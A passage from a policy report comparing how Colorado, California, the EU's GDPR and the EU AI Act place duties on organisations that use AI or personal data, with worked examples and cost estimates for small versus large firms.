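Under Colorado's 2024 law, the agency would have been a deployer, since the ranking helps decide who gets a job. With fewer than 50 employees, it could have skipped the risk programme, the impact assessment and the website statement, as long as it met the other conditions. It would still have had to notify all 2,000 applicants and give 1,900 of them the main reasons for their rejection.

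Under Colorado's 2026 law, the agency's size makes no difference and the ranking is clearly covered. The agency can post one notice on its application page, but it has to send 1,900 explanations within 30 days of the decisions. It could use a template for most of this work. If 5% of rejected applicants ask for human review and each review takes half an hour, the agency will spend about 48 hours a year on these reviews. Examining every applicant for five minutes, as in the California example, would take 167 hours.

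The vendor must supply documentation that helps the agency write its explanations, but only if the vendor marketed, configured or licensed the tool for this kind of decision. If the agency uses a general tool on its own initiative, it may not get that documentation. The agency also cannot use a contract to shift liability for its own discrimination to the vendor, because the law voids such clauses.

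In California, the agency is well below the revenue threshold. It also falls outside the other criteria if it trades data on fewer than 100,000 people and earns no more than half of its revenue from selling or sharing data. A recruiter should check that share of revenue, because employers pay it to supply candidates. Ordinary placements should not count, though, because the privacy act does not treat a disclosure the person requested as a sale.

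| Rule | Does the agency's size help? | What must it do? |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado, 2024 | Yes, with fewer than 50 staff | Reasonable care, notice, reasons, correction and appeal |
| Colorado, 2026 | No | Notice, explanation, correction, human review and records |
| California | Yes, unless it meets a data criterion | Nothing |

If the agency grew to $30 million in revenue, California's rules would cover it as a business, but its recruiters' involvement might still keep the tool outside the definition. If the agency began rejecting the lowest-ranked 80% of applicants without anyone reading their applications, the tool would fall within the definition. Colorado's law would apply in either case.

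### Do use-based duties burden trivial uses?

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), policy analyst Dean Ball and law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan object to the whole approach of regulating AI by its uses, and would rather regulate the largest developers. They argue that a rule based on uses has to sort through the countless tasks for which businesses use general-purpose AI, most of them harmless, and that its paperwork falls on organisations that have little to do with the gravest risks. One of their examples of such a rule is Texas HB 1709, a bill from late 2024 that would have required impact assessments and other safeguards from businesses that used AI in consequential decisions.

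HB 1709 exempted small businesses as the federal Small Business Administration defines them, which weakens the example. The SBA's size limits vary by industry, and the one for employment agencies is well above $5 million in revenue, so the 40-person agency would have been exempt. Texas later passed a narrower law instead. HB 1709 is better evidence of what use-based duties might cost medium-sized and large firms.

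Colorado's new text also resolves part of the objection by excluding spell-checkers, routine scheduling, customer-service triage, marketing, and clerical uses in general. An office that uses a chatbot to draft letters or arrange interviews has no duties under the statute for doing so.

These exclusions cover trivial uses, but a small user can still make a serious decision. A shop that ranks 20 applicants for one vacancy has the same kinds of duties as a bank that ranks 20,000. The shop also has to find out whether its use is excluded, which can be hard because software changes after an organisation buys it. The Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 26-189 Fiscal Note* (2026) reports that officials assumed in 2024 that the original law would not apply to any existing state computer system. Vendors then built generative AI into many ordinary products, and the state's technology office had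 to start cataloguing its systems and evaluating their risk.

The objection is therefore stronger against heavy duties, such as yearly impact assessments, than against Colorado's current ones. A shop can post a notice and adapt a template without a compliance department. It is still unclear how much the remaining work will cost small firms.

### What the states expect it to cost

Colorado's fiscal note covers the state's own finances and does not estimate what businesses will pay. It puts the state's cost at $56,286, mostly for 0.4 of a full-time lawyer position for one year to write the rules. The Colorado Legislative Council Staff expect the attorney general to handle complaints within existing resources.

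California published several estimates as its rules changed. In July 2024 the California Privacy Protection Agency (2024) estimated that the duties on automated decisions would cost at most $1.43 billion, or about $27,400 per business, assuming they applied to all 52,326 businesses. The following month, economists prepared a fuller assessment for the agency, *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment* (Behnke, Chang and colleagues, 2024). It put the direct costs of the whole package at $3.5 billion in the first year, according to the California Department of Finance (2024). CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, reported that $0.8 billion of this was for notices and opt-outs on automated decisions.

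The agency then limited ADMT to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decisions, and removed duties that applied merely because a business profiled people for behavioural advertising, according to Bloomberg Government's *California’s ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape*. The National Law Review reports that the agency expected the revision to cut first-year costs by about $2.25 billion overall, and the cost of the automated-decision rules by 83%. If the 83% applies to the $0.8 billion, about $0.14 billion remains. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025), which opposed even the revised rules, cited the state's figure of $1.2 billion for the package.

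The agency counted 52,326 covered businesses both before and after the revision, so the savings came from changing which activities the rules covered, not from exempting more firms by size. People lost protections in some of the situations the earlier draft covered, so the 83% saving is not purely a gain in efficiency.

The final cost form includes figures for small businesses, but again only for the whole package. A small business would pay between $6,058 and $38,225 at the start and $16,377 a year after that, compared with $20,431 a year for a typical business. The yearly cost is only about 20% lower for a small business, as one would expect if most of it is fixed. For a firm with $5 million in revenue, $16,377 is 0.33% of revenue, while $20,431 is 0.07% for a firm with $28 million.

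These figures cannot apply to every covered business. The form's total of $4.8 billion over ten years averages about $9,200 per business per year, well below either yearly figure. The higher figures presumably describe businesses that must carry out most of the package, including cybersecurity audits, so they are a poor guide to the cost of the automated-decision rules alone. They also cannot be applied to Colorado, which imposes different duties.

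The 2024 estimate is also limited because, as CalChamber points out, it counted wages and contractors but not how businesses or consumers would respond to the rules. It therefore omits the cost to a firm that stops using a tool, or that pays staff to review every decision in order to escape the definition.

### What a comparison could show after January 2027

We have no evidence yet on how businesses behave under either regime, because the duties on automated decisions do not begin until 1 January 2027. Enforcement could start later in Colorado. In April 2026, a federal court ordered the state's attorney general not to enforce the 2024 law or any amendment to it until he has finished his rules and the court has ruled in a case brought by the AI company xAI.

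Only the attorney general can enforce the Colorado law's disclosure duties and consumer rights. The maximum penalty is $20,000 per violation, so 1,900 missing explanations could in theory cost the recruitment agency $38 million if each counted separately. But until 2030, the attorney general must first give a deployer 60 days to fix a violation if he thinks it can be fixed. He can skip this step if the violation was knowing or repeated. A small firm that has never heard of the law may therefore risk little by not complying until it is notified of a violation.

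Comparing the two states could show whether a uniform duty discourages small firms from using AI. Researchers could follow small and large employers in both states from before 2027. If small employers in Colorado stopped using ranking tools while similar ones in California kept using them, and large employers changed their use by about the same amount in both states, the uniform duty would be a likely cause. Comparing only total AI use in each state would be much less informative, because the laws differ in their duties and definitions as well as in whom they cover.

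Changes to the tools would be further evidence of avoidance. Vendors might remove scores from products they sell in Colorado, or add a human approval step for customers in California. Bunching of businesses just below $28 million in revenue would be harder to interpret, because crossing that line subjects a business to all of California's privacy law, not just its rules on automated decisions. Researchers would need to check whether bunching increases after the new duties begin.

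From January 2028 Colorado's attorney general must report each year how many actions he has filed against deployers and developers, how many chances to cure violations he has offered them, and how many of those chances they have missed. The law does not require him to break these figures down by firm size. The figures also won't show how many businesses used a covered tool without telling anyone, and the same gap made New York's compliance rate impossible to calculate. A survey of employers in both states before the duties begin in January would at least show how many were already using such tools.

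## The EU's data protection law: what a nearly uniform duty cost small firms

Colorado's and California's duties on automated decisions have not yet taken effect, but the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 25 May 2018. It covers the use of personal data, with or without AI, and is the best-measured example of a nearly uniform duty on the users of a technology. Because the duty took effect on the same day in almost every industry, economists could compare firms before and after that date, and European firms with American ones.

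The GDPR binds any organisation that processes the personal data of people in the EU, wherever it is based. A hairdresser with a client list must protect the data, have a lawful ground for using it, and let clients see, correct or delete it, just as a bank must. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of annual revenue, whichever is larger, so every firm with less than €500 million in revenue has the same €20 million ceiling. For a firm that earns €5 million, that is four times its annual revenue. Regulators have to keep fines proportionate, so a small firm is unlikely to pay close to the maximum.

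### An exemption that few firms can use

The GDPR has one exemption based on size, which is from the duty to keep a register of what personal data an organisation processes, why, and who receives it. According to PPC Land's *GDPR relaxes record-keeping for companies under 750 employees*, organisations with fewer than 250 employees are exempt only if their processing is occasional and involves no special categories of data, such as health or religion.

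A firm loses the exemption just by paying its staff every month, because that means processing their data regularly. A furniture shop with 30 employees probably also has a customer list and a file of sick notes. It has to record all of this, so the exemption covers very little of what it does with data.

In May 2025 the European Commission proposed raising the threshold to 750 employees. Its stated reason, which Europalov, a Norwegian site on EU law, reproduces, was that firms growing past 250 employees face a "cliff-edge" of new obligations. Negotiators later settled on 1,000 employees and rewrote the conditions. Under the agreed text, in the Council of the European Union's *Omnibus IV* (2026), an organisation below the threshold would need records only for:

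- processing that is likely to create a high risk for people
- core activities that require a data protection officer, such as monitoring people on a large scale

The European Parliament adopted the package in November 2026, but the Council must still formally adopt it, according to European Parliament Research's *Plenary round-up* (2026). The old exemption applies until the new text takes effect.

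For most small firms, the new conditions matter more than the new employee threshold. The furniture shop could stop keeping records of how it processes data for payroll, orders and, in most cases, sick notes. If it used software to reject job applicants, it would probably still have to document that use, because the GDPR treats extensive automated evaluation that leads to serious decisions as high-risk. An advertising company with 30 employees that tracks millions of people would have to document the tracking.

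The "cliff-edge" argument is weak for the GDPR. A firm with 249 employees already has to keep most of the records, so hiring one more person changes little. The change at 1,000 employees would be larger, because a firm that reached that threshold would have to start recording its low-risk processing too. But the rest of the GDPR applies above and below the threshold, which limits what a firm could gain by splitting up or not hiring.

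### What compliance cost

The GDPR affected firms in three ways that are easy to confuse. Firms spent money and staff time on compliance, they lost the use of some data, and some suppliers lost business to larger rivals that customers may have considered safer.

Some of the most direct evidence on compliance costs comes from an October 2019 survey of 650 German app developers. Of these, 85% named administrative burdens as a challenge, 48% named additional costs, and 36% named a lack of knowledge about the details (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022, *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*). Developers mentioned paying for legal advice and data protection officers, and much of this compliance cost is fixed.

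Estimates in euros are less reliable. Slides by the economist Jiménez Hernández put the cost at about €1.7 million for a small or medium-sized firm and more than €70 million for a large organisation. That would be €8,500 per employee for a firm with 200 employees and €1,400 for one with 50,000. But the figures come from consultancy and industry surveys, and they can't describe the typical hairdresser or furniture shop, because €1.7 million is more than many small firms earn in a year.

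Frey and Presidente (2024), in *Privacy regulation and firm performance*, looked at profits instead. They measured how much each industry in each country sold to the EU, then compared firms in more and less exposed industries before and after 2018. Technology firms' profits fell by 2.1% but their sales did not fall, which suggests that the cause was higher costs rather than lost customers. In an earlier account of the research, Frey and Presidente reported that profits fell by 8% and sales by 2% across all the firms they studied. The final published estimate is the 2.1%, which covers only technology firms.

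Frey told Tech Monitor that the GDPR had benefited bigger technology companies at the expense of smaller ones. In VoxEU's *How data privacy regulation shaped firm performance globally*, he and Presidente explain that large companies have more money and expertise for compliance and may find it easier to get people's consent. Facebook reportedly hired about 1,000 engineers, managers and lawyers in response to the law. A small firm cannot do that, although it also has much less data to manage. The 2.1% is an average for technology firms, so it does not show how much more the small ones lost.

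### Losing the use of data

The GDPR also made data more expensive to keep and use. Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues measured this in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, a working paper revised in February 2026, using records from a large cloud-computing provider. They compared changes at EU firms with changes at similar American firms. In response to the law, EU firms reduced their data storage by 26% and their data processing by 15% relative to the American firms.

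From these changes, Demirer and colleagues estimated that the GDPR was equivalent to a 22% increase in the cost of data. Total production costs rose by only 0.1% to 0.6%, because data plays a small role in production compared with computing. For a firm with €5 million in production costs, that is an increase of €5,000 to €30,000.

This method probably misses much of the fixed cost. It infers the cost of data from how much data firms chose to use, but a legal bill that is the same for any amount of data gives a firm no reason to store less. The estimate therefore reflects the cost of using data under the GDPR better than the cost of learning the rules, which burdens small firms most. Some of the American firms may also have had European customers and had to comply themselves, in which case the comparison understates the law's effect.

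A cost increase below 1% can cause a 2.1% fall in profits because profits are usually much smaller than costs. Suppose a firm has €100 in sales and €90 in costs. If its costs rise by 0.2%, or €0.18, its profit falls from €10 to €9.82, a drop of 1.8%. The two studies cover different firms, but their results are compatible.

Firms that earn their money from data lost more. In the German survey, 38% of the developers who relied on advertising reported lower revenue under the GDPR, as did almost all of those who sold data. A furniture shop loses little by deleting an old mailing list, but the same rule can remove most of the income of a small developer whose free app depends on targeted advertising.

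### Why large suppliers gained market share

Most websites use outside suppliers for services such as advertising and measuring traffic. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, recorded the suppliers of more than 27,000 leading websites before and after the GDPR took effect. In the week after enforcement began, their use of these suppliers fell by 15% for EU residents. Websites were more likely to keep the top suppliers than the others, and concentration in the suppliers' market rose by 17%.

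Large suppliers can gain market share this way even while they lose customers. Suppose 800 websites use a large supplier and 200 use a small one. If each supplier loses 100 websites, the large one loses an eighth of its customers and the small one loses half. The large supplier's share rises from 80% to 87.5%, even though no website has switched to it.

The small supplier can lose these customers even if it complies perfectly and at little cost. Johnson and Shriver suggest in their slides that websites may expect large suppliers to comply better, or may simply prefer their products. The increase in concentration came mostly from suppliers that use personal data, which fits the first explanation because a website's legal risk lies with those suppliers. But a website that has to cut suppliers would also keep the products it values most, so fear of the law may not fully explain the increase.

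The effect may also have been brief. Janßen and colleagues, summarising this research, note that websites' use of outside suppliers fell only temporarily. The figures for that one week are therefore weak evidence that a uniform duty permanently concentrates a market.

### Did the GDPR remove a third of Android apps?

The most dramatic estimate comes from Google Play, the main shop for Android apps. Janßen and colleagues followed 4.1 million apps from July 2016 to October 2019. The shop had 2.8 million apps at the end of 2017, and by the end of 2018 that number had fallen by almost a million, or about 32%. The number of new apps per quarter fell by 47.2%. The researchers concluded that the GDPR caused more than a third of available apps to leave and created a "lost generation" of apps that were never released.

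The law applied to any developer with users in the EU, so the researchers could find few unaffected apps and mainly compared the market before and after the law. This makes it hard to rule out other causes. Kollnig and Binns (2022), in *Response*, argue that the main cause was Google's removal of old, low-quality and copycat apps, and of apps that used sensitive data without a privacy policy. More than 116,000 apps disappeared on one day in late March 2018, almost two months before the GDPR took effect. Apple's App Store lost only about a tenth of its apps in the quarters after the law, about the same proportion as before.

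The objection is strong for existing apps. Apple's App Store is not a true control group, because the GDPR applies there too, but a law that made a third of apps unviable on Google's platform should have done more damage on Apple's than it did. But in the German survey, one in seven developers had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in 11 had decided not to launch an app they had developed. Without Google's records, nobody can say how many of the missing apps were lost because of the law and how many Google removed.

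The fall in new apps is harder to attribute to Google, because Apple's App Store also saw a drop of about half. The decline began on both platforms in the second half of 2017. Janßen and colleagues believe that developers were anticipating the law, which is plausible because the EU had passed it in April 2016. But a worldwide slowdown in app development would have produced the same pattern, and the study has no comparison market outside the law's reach to test for one.

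How much users lost depends on which apps disappeared. The existing apps that left had few users, which is consistent with developers removing apps that were not worth bringing into compliance. But developers cannot easily predict which new apps will succeed. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations within a year of launch fell nearly as much as the total, so the missing ones were not just the weakest ideas. Using a model of the market, Janßen and colleagues estimated that the fall in new apps would eventually cut consumer surplus, the value users get beyond what they pay, by 32%. This estimate depends on the assumption that the GDPR caused the fall.

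### What privacy was worth, and who enforced it

The 32% figure also leaves out most of what the law was meant to achieve. Janßen and colleagues acknowledge that the GDPR may improve privacy in valuable ways that their measure misses because users do not notice them. Apps became less intrusive after the law, although this partly continued an earlier trend. If an app had been collecting people's contacts and locations without good reason, its disappearance may have been a gain. Frey and Presidente did not try to measure the benefits either, according to Tech Monitor. Without a figure for the harm the duty prevented, Bradford's break-even formula cannot show whether small firms should have been exempt.

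A duty that is uniform in law is also less uniform in practice if the authorities enforce it unevenly. Janßen and colleagues cite 1,054 fines by April 2022, or about 270 a year, across millions of organisations. At that rate, a small business such as a hairdresser was very unlikely to be fined for ignoring the GDPR. The fines totalled more than €1.6 billion, including €225 million for WhatsApp.

Small app developers were less likely to escape notice because they had to satisfy Google as well as the authorities. Kollnig and Binns note that Google and Apple increasingly act as privacy regulators and face little oversight themselves. Google could remove an app that lacked a privacy policy without waiting for a complaint or imposing a fine. No company has that power over small firms such as hairdressers, so studies of apps may overstate the GDPR's burden on small firms in general.

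### What applies to AI

Of the GDPR's effects, compliance costs are the most likely to recur under duties on AI use. Like a small firm under the GDPR, a small employer in New York or Colorado has to learn the rules and prepare notices before it makes its first decision. But the GDPR figures can't show how much each duty would cost, because they reflect a broad set of duties that began together, and no study separates the cost of a notice or a record from the rest. The available cost figures for the EU's AI Act are still forecasts.

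The loss of data is less relevant to New York's audits and Colorado's explanations, which do not stop an employer from using its data. A 26% fall in storage would therefore not be a sensible forecast for either law. Employers might prefer well-known AI vendors for the same reasons that websites kept large suppliers, but the website study did not test this.

The GDPR already applies to AI that processes personal data, but the EU is considering special treatment for AI. In October 2026, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (White) reported that the member states had agreed their position on a separate package that would, among other changes, make it easier to train AI. An earlier draft allowed organisations to process special categories of data to develop and operate AI systems. In comments that the Council of the European Union (2026) circulated in March, Latvia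 objected that an exception for one technology could undermine the GDPR's technological neutrality and fragment the law. Such an exception could also encourage definitional exit, because a firm that wanted to use health data would have a reason to describe ordinary software as AI.

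## The EU AI Act's duties on organisations that use AI

The EU's AI Act covers organisations that use AI as well as those that build it, and most of its duties for users depend on what they use AI for. Its definition of a deployer excludes only people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, according to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the Act marked up by the law firm Osborne Clarke. A self-employed plumber who drafts quotes with a chatbot and a bank that uses AI to score loan applicants are both deployers. The Act also binds deployers outside the EU if the output is for use inside it, so moving the work abroad is not an easy way to avoid these duties.

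None of these duties depends on a deployer's staff, revenue or computing power. Some bind every deployer, and the others bind every deployer that uses AI in a particular way:

| Duty | Which deployers have it | When it starts |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid banned practices | All | February 2025, or December 2026 for the newest ban |
| Support staff's knowledge of AI | All | February 2025, in a softer form since July 2026 |
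| Disclose certain AI content and uses | Those who publish deepfakes or some AI-written texts, or who use emotion recognition or biometric categorisation | August 2026 |
| Oversee the system, keep logs and inform people | Users of high-risk systems | December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| Assess the effect on fundamental rights | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and users of AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance | December 2027 |

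### Duties that already apply

The European Commission's official guide, *AI Act*, lists nine banned practices, including social scoring, harmful manipulation and the untargeted collection of faces from the internet for recognition databases. Most small firms will never do any of these, but an employer of any size could break the ban on emotion recognition at work by buying call-centre software that infers employees' moods from their voices.

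The newest ban, which took effect on 2 December 2026, covers AI that produces child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, a provider can break the ban by releasing a system without adequate safeguards, but a deployer breaks it only by using a system for the purpose of making such material. A photographer who retouches ordinary portraits with an inadequately safeguarded tool therefore does not break the ban, even if the tool accidentally produces something unlawful.

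Exempting small firms from a ban would make little sense. A firm complies mostly by not doing what is banned, so its only fixed cost is finding out what the ban covers.

Every deployer must also support its staff's AI literacy, meaning the knowledge they need to use AI sensibly and notice its risks. The original Act required deployers to ensure that staff had enough of this knowledge. The European Commission proposed dropping this duty, but the European Parliament insisted on keeping a softer version, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Deployers must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but do not have to guarantee that any employee reaches a particular level.

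The right measures depend on what staff already know, how they use AI and whom it affects. A page of advice might be enough for a plumber, while a hospital that uses AI in diagnosis would need proper training. The same duty therefore requires more work from some organisations than from others. The European Union justified the softer wording partly by citing the burden on smaller enterprises, but large firms benefit from it too. Colorado similarly replaced its small-business exemption with lighter duties for everyone.

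The disclosure duties began on 2 August 2026. The Commission published its guidelines on them less than two weeks earlier (Piñeiro, 2026, *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores*), which left small firms little time to prepare. A deployer must label deepfakes and tell people when it uses emotion recognition or biometric categorisation on them. It must also disclose that AI generated a text if the text is published to inform the public about matters of public interest.

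This last duty does not apply if a person reviews the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A local newsletter can easily meet that condition by having its editor read each article. For a website that publishes thousands of automated articles a day, labelling them is much cheaper than reviewing them. As with human review in California, avoiding the duty costs more as use grows.

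### What users of high-risk systems must do

The Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products that need an outside safety assessment, or is itself such a product. It also treats systems as high-risk if they serve listed purposes, which include hiring, credit scoring, exam marking and access to public benefits. The provider carries the heaviest duties, such as testing the system and writing its technical documentation.

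The European Commission's *Article 26*, the official text on deployers of high-risk systems, contains no exemption based on size. These deployers must:

- follow the provider's instructions
- put competent, trained people with enough authority in charge of oversight
- make sure that any input data they control is relevant and sufficiently representative
- monitor the system, report serious incidents, and stop using it if they have reason to think it presents a risk
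- keep its automatic logs for at least six months, as far as they control them
- tell employees and their representatives before using it on them at work
- tell people when a system on the list makes or helps make a decision about them

People can also obtain an explanation of individual decisions based on a listed system, as Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* notes.

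If the 40-person recruitment agency from the Colorado example were in Lyon and used its AI tool to rank the same 2,000 applicants a year, it would have to tell them all about the tool, train a recruiter to oversee it and keep the logs. Unlike in New York, it would not have to commission a bias audit, because the Act makes the tool's provider responsible for checking the training data for bias.

The duties are uniform on paper, but some large deployers can meet them more easily. A bank can satisfy the monitoring duty by following the governance rules that financial law already imposes on it. The recruitment agency has no such rules and has to set up its monitoring from scratch.

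Only some deployers have to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before using it, again depending on the kind of organisation and use. A small lender that scores borrowers with AI must do the assessment, but a large private retailer that screens job applicants with AI generally need not. Under the 2026 amendment, the Commission's AI Office must supply a template for these assessments, and deployers of every size can use it and reuse parts of an assessment they have already done under the GDPR.

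### Later dates, and an exception for older systems

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, has been in force since 27 July 2026. Its most important change for deployers is that duties for the listed high-risk uses will begin on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products on 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027.

The main reason was that the technical standards were late. A provider that follows an official standard can presume it complies with the matching part of the Act, so it doesn't have to work out each requirement for itself. According to European Parliament Research's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first of these standards, on quality management, in October 2026 and are still developing the others.

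A less obvious provision may postpone the duties for much longer. If a provider has put at least one unit of a high-risk system on the EU market before the relevant date, the high-risk rules apply to that type and model only after a significant change to its design. The exception covers "operators", a term that includes deployers. An employer could therefore buy a ranking tool in 2029 and have no high-risk duties, provided that the vendor launched the same model by November 2027 and has not significantly changed its design since. Public authorities and their providers, however, must comply by August 2030.

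Vendors now have a reason to launch products before December 2027 and to avoid redesigning them afterwards. Researchers could test whether launches bunch around the deadline by counting the hiring and credit tools released in the months before and after it. The exception will probably help AI vendors less than makers of ordinary machinery, because an AI product whose design is frozen soon becomes outdated. But the Act sets no numerical threshold for a "significant" design change, so vendors can update their products and argue that the changes are minor.

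### Relief for small mid-caps mostly helps providers

The Act already gave some relief to small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), which in the EU have fewer than 250 employees and either up to €50 million in turnover or up to €43 million in assets. The amendment extended much of this relief to small mid-caps. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), another law firm's summary, describes these as companies that have outgrown the SME limits but still employ fewer than 750 people. They must also stay within at least one of two financial limits: €150 million for turnover and €129 million for assets.

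The European Union's stated reason was that growing firms suddenly face the rules for large enterprises once they stop being SMEs. This is the same "cliff-edge" argument that the Commission made for relaxing the GDPR's record-keeping duty. For deployers, it is even weaker here, because their duties are the same before and after they cross the line. Most of the relief concerns work that only providers do:

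| Relief | Who qualifies | Does it help a deployer? |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified technical documentation | SMEs and small mid-caps | No |
| Quality management in proportion to size | All providers, especially SMEs and small mid-caps | No |
| Simplified parts of quality management | SMEs without partner or linked companies | No |
| Priority access to an EU testing scheme | SMEs and small mid-caps | Rarely, because the scheme is for developing and testing systems |
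| Lower maximum fines | SMEs, and small mid-caps except for banned practices | Yes |
| Attention to the firm's viability when authorities set penalties | SMEs and small mid-caps | Yes |

The only substantial new benefit for a small mid-cap that just uses AI is a lower maximum fine, which does not reduce its compliance work. For most violations, the maximum is normally €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but for a small mid-cap it is now whichever is lower. If the company has €100 million in turnover, its maximum falls from €15 million to €3 million.

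The new rule also leaves sharp jumps in the maximum fine. A small mid-cap that uses a banned practice still faces a maximum of €35 million or 7% of turnover, whichever is higher, whereas an SME faces the lower of the two. An SME with €50 million in turnover could pay at most €3.5 million, but if it grew into a small mid-cap, the maximum would be €35 million. Few firms are likely to limit their growth for this reason, because these are only maximums and authorities must keep fines proportionate.

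An SME can use the simplified quality-management rule only if it has no partner or linked companies, so a large provider cannot qualify by moving its AI work into a small subsidiary. Deployers have no similar reason to move their AI work into a smaller entity, since it would have all the same duties.

### When a provider decides that a listed system is not high-risk

The list of high-risk uses covers whole fields, such as hiring, and could therefore include trivial software. The European Commission's *Article 6*, the official text of the classification rule, lets a provider conclude that a listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm and its purpose is one of the following:

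- a narrow procedural task, such as converting CVs into a standard format
- improving something a person has already finished, such as the wording of a letter
- detecting departures from earlier patterns of decisions, without replacing or influencing a person's assessment unless someone properly reviews it
- preparing for an assessment, for example by translating CVs before a recruiter reads them

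A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. Profiling means automatically using a person's data to evaluate aspects of them, such as their likely performance at work. A tool that scores applicants would normally do this, so its provider could not use the exception. The tool would still be high-risk if its score had only 30% of the weight, which can be enough to avoid New York's duties, or if a recruiter made every decision, which can be enough in California.

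This is the Act's main route for definitional exit, and the provider decides whether to take it. If a provider correctly classifies its tool as not high-risk, all its customers also avoid the high-risk duties when they use it. The provider can advertise this, which gives it a reason to remove scores from a product or to describe a ranking as a summary.

However, the provider has to describe the system consistently, because its intended purpose depends on the provider's sales material and public statements as well as the instructions and technical documents. A provider that advertises a tool for "finding your best candidates" would struggle to argue that the tool only translates CVs.

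The provider must also write down its assessment before it sells the system, and show the assessment to national authorities if they ask. It must then register the system in an EU database. Since the amendment, the entry must contain the information listed in Section B of the European Commission's *Annex VIII*: contact details for the provider and any representative, the system's trade name and intended purpose, the condition that the provider says makes it not high-risk, and whether it is still on the market.

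Since the amendment, this list no longer includes a summary of the provider's grounds for the classification or the countries where the system is available. An outsider can therefore see that a provider relies on the "preparatory task" condition but not why it thinks the condition applies. Only the authorities can obtain the full reasoning.

Even this shorter entry would have helped the researchers in New York, who could not tell employers that had decided the law didn't apply from employers that were ignoring it. In the EU, anyone with access to the register will be able to count how many vendors claim each exception. But the entries will not show which employers use a tool. They will also omit vendors that consider their products outside the list, or not AI at all, because those vendors have nothing to register. The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk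 AI systems* makes these the first two questions to settle.

Honest providers may also find classification difficult. In a 2023 study, the German initiative appliedAI examined 106 AI systems used in companies. It classed 18% as high-risk and 42% as not high-risk, and could not clearly classify the remaining 40%, so the true high-risk share of the sample could have been anywhere from 18% to 58%. The sample was not representative of all companies, and the study came out before lawmakers had agreed the final text, including the exceptions above. Those exceptions may have settled some unclear cases, but phrases such as "narrow procedural task" create new ones.

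The Act set a deadline of 2 February 2026 for official examples, which should help organisations tell whether a system is high-risk. But the European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* were still a draft that summer, with a public consultation open until 23 July.

### How a small user can become a provider

Under the Act, a deployer that changes a system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. A 12-person company could do this without realising it by setting up a general chatbot to rank job applicants.

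The original provider normally has to give the new one the necessary documentation and technical access. Under the final text of the EU's amended rule, it is exempt from this duty if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. Chatbot vendors have good reason to include that restriction in their terms. The small company would then have to document and test a system it did not build, with little help from the vendor.

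This company would qualify for the relief for small providers, so it could use the simplified documentation form. A firm that builds its own hiring tool could also use the form, since the Act counts it as a provider even if it never sells the tool. Most small employers, though, would spend far less by buying a product whose vendor has already accepted the provider's duties, or by not using the chatbot on applicants.

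### What compliance is expected to cost

All the available figures are still forecasts, because the high-risk duties have not begun.

The best-known estimates come from 2021. *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence in Europe*, which Renda, Arroyo and colleagues prepared for the Commission, dealt mainly with providers. The Commission's proposal for the Act added a figure for users, based on the staff time they would spend on human oversight. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) attributes another estimate to the Commission but does not name the document it came from, so that estimate deserves less weight.

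| Forecast | Who pays | Amount | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, 2021 | Deployer | €5,000 to €8,000 a year | The cost is staff time for human oversight |
| Renda and colleagues, one system | Provider | About €29,000 | The system costs €170,000 to develop and the provider does none of the required work already |
| Renda and colleagues, quality management | Provider | €193,000 to €330,000 at the start, then about €71,000 a year | The provider has no quality-management system |
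| Mills | Mainly the provider | €23,850 to €40,400 per system | Product-safety rules already cover the system |

In November 2025 the Commission also forecast that its package of digital reforms would save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. The package included changes to data and cybersecurity rules, so this total does not measure what a deployer will save under the AI Act. A delay also postpones costs without necessarily reducing them.

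To illustrate the deployer figure, suppose a 12-person firm and a 1,200-person firm each have €150,000 in turnover per employee, use one high-risk hiring tool and spend €8,000 a year on oversight.

| | 12-person firm | 1,200-person firm |
|---|---|---|
| Turnover | €1.8 million | €180 million |
| Oversight at €8,000 a year | 0.44% of turnover | 0.004% |
| Oversight at ten times that cost for the larger firm | 0.44% | 0.04% |
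| Setting up quality management at €193,000, if the firm becomes a provider | 10.7% | 0.11% |

The duty looks a hundred times heavier for the small firm in the first comparison because that comparison assumes both firms spend the same amount. But oversight takes longer when there are more applicants. If staff time costs €40 an hour, €8,000 pays for 200 hours. A 12-person firm with 60 applicants a year would have more than three hours for each, far more than it is likely to need. The forecast is therefore probably too high for the smallest deployers and too low for the largest.

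A firm's role matters more than its size in this example. As a deployer, the small firm spends less than half a percent of its turnover, even on a generous estimate. If it accidentally becomes a provider, setting up quality management alone could cost more than a tenth of its turnover. The simplified rules for SMEs should reduce that figure, though by how much is unknown.

The 2021 forecasts may also have underestimated how hard the rules would be to comply with. In the amending regulation, the European Union acknowledged that the compliance burden was "heavier than expected" and blamed late standards and the slow creation of national authorities. Both problems should shrink as the standards arrive, so they are more a reason to expect high costs for organisations that comply early than permanently high costs for everyone.

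### The case for ignoring size

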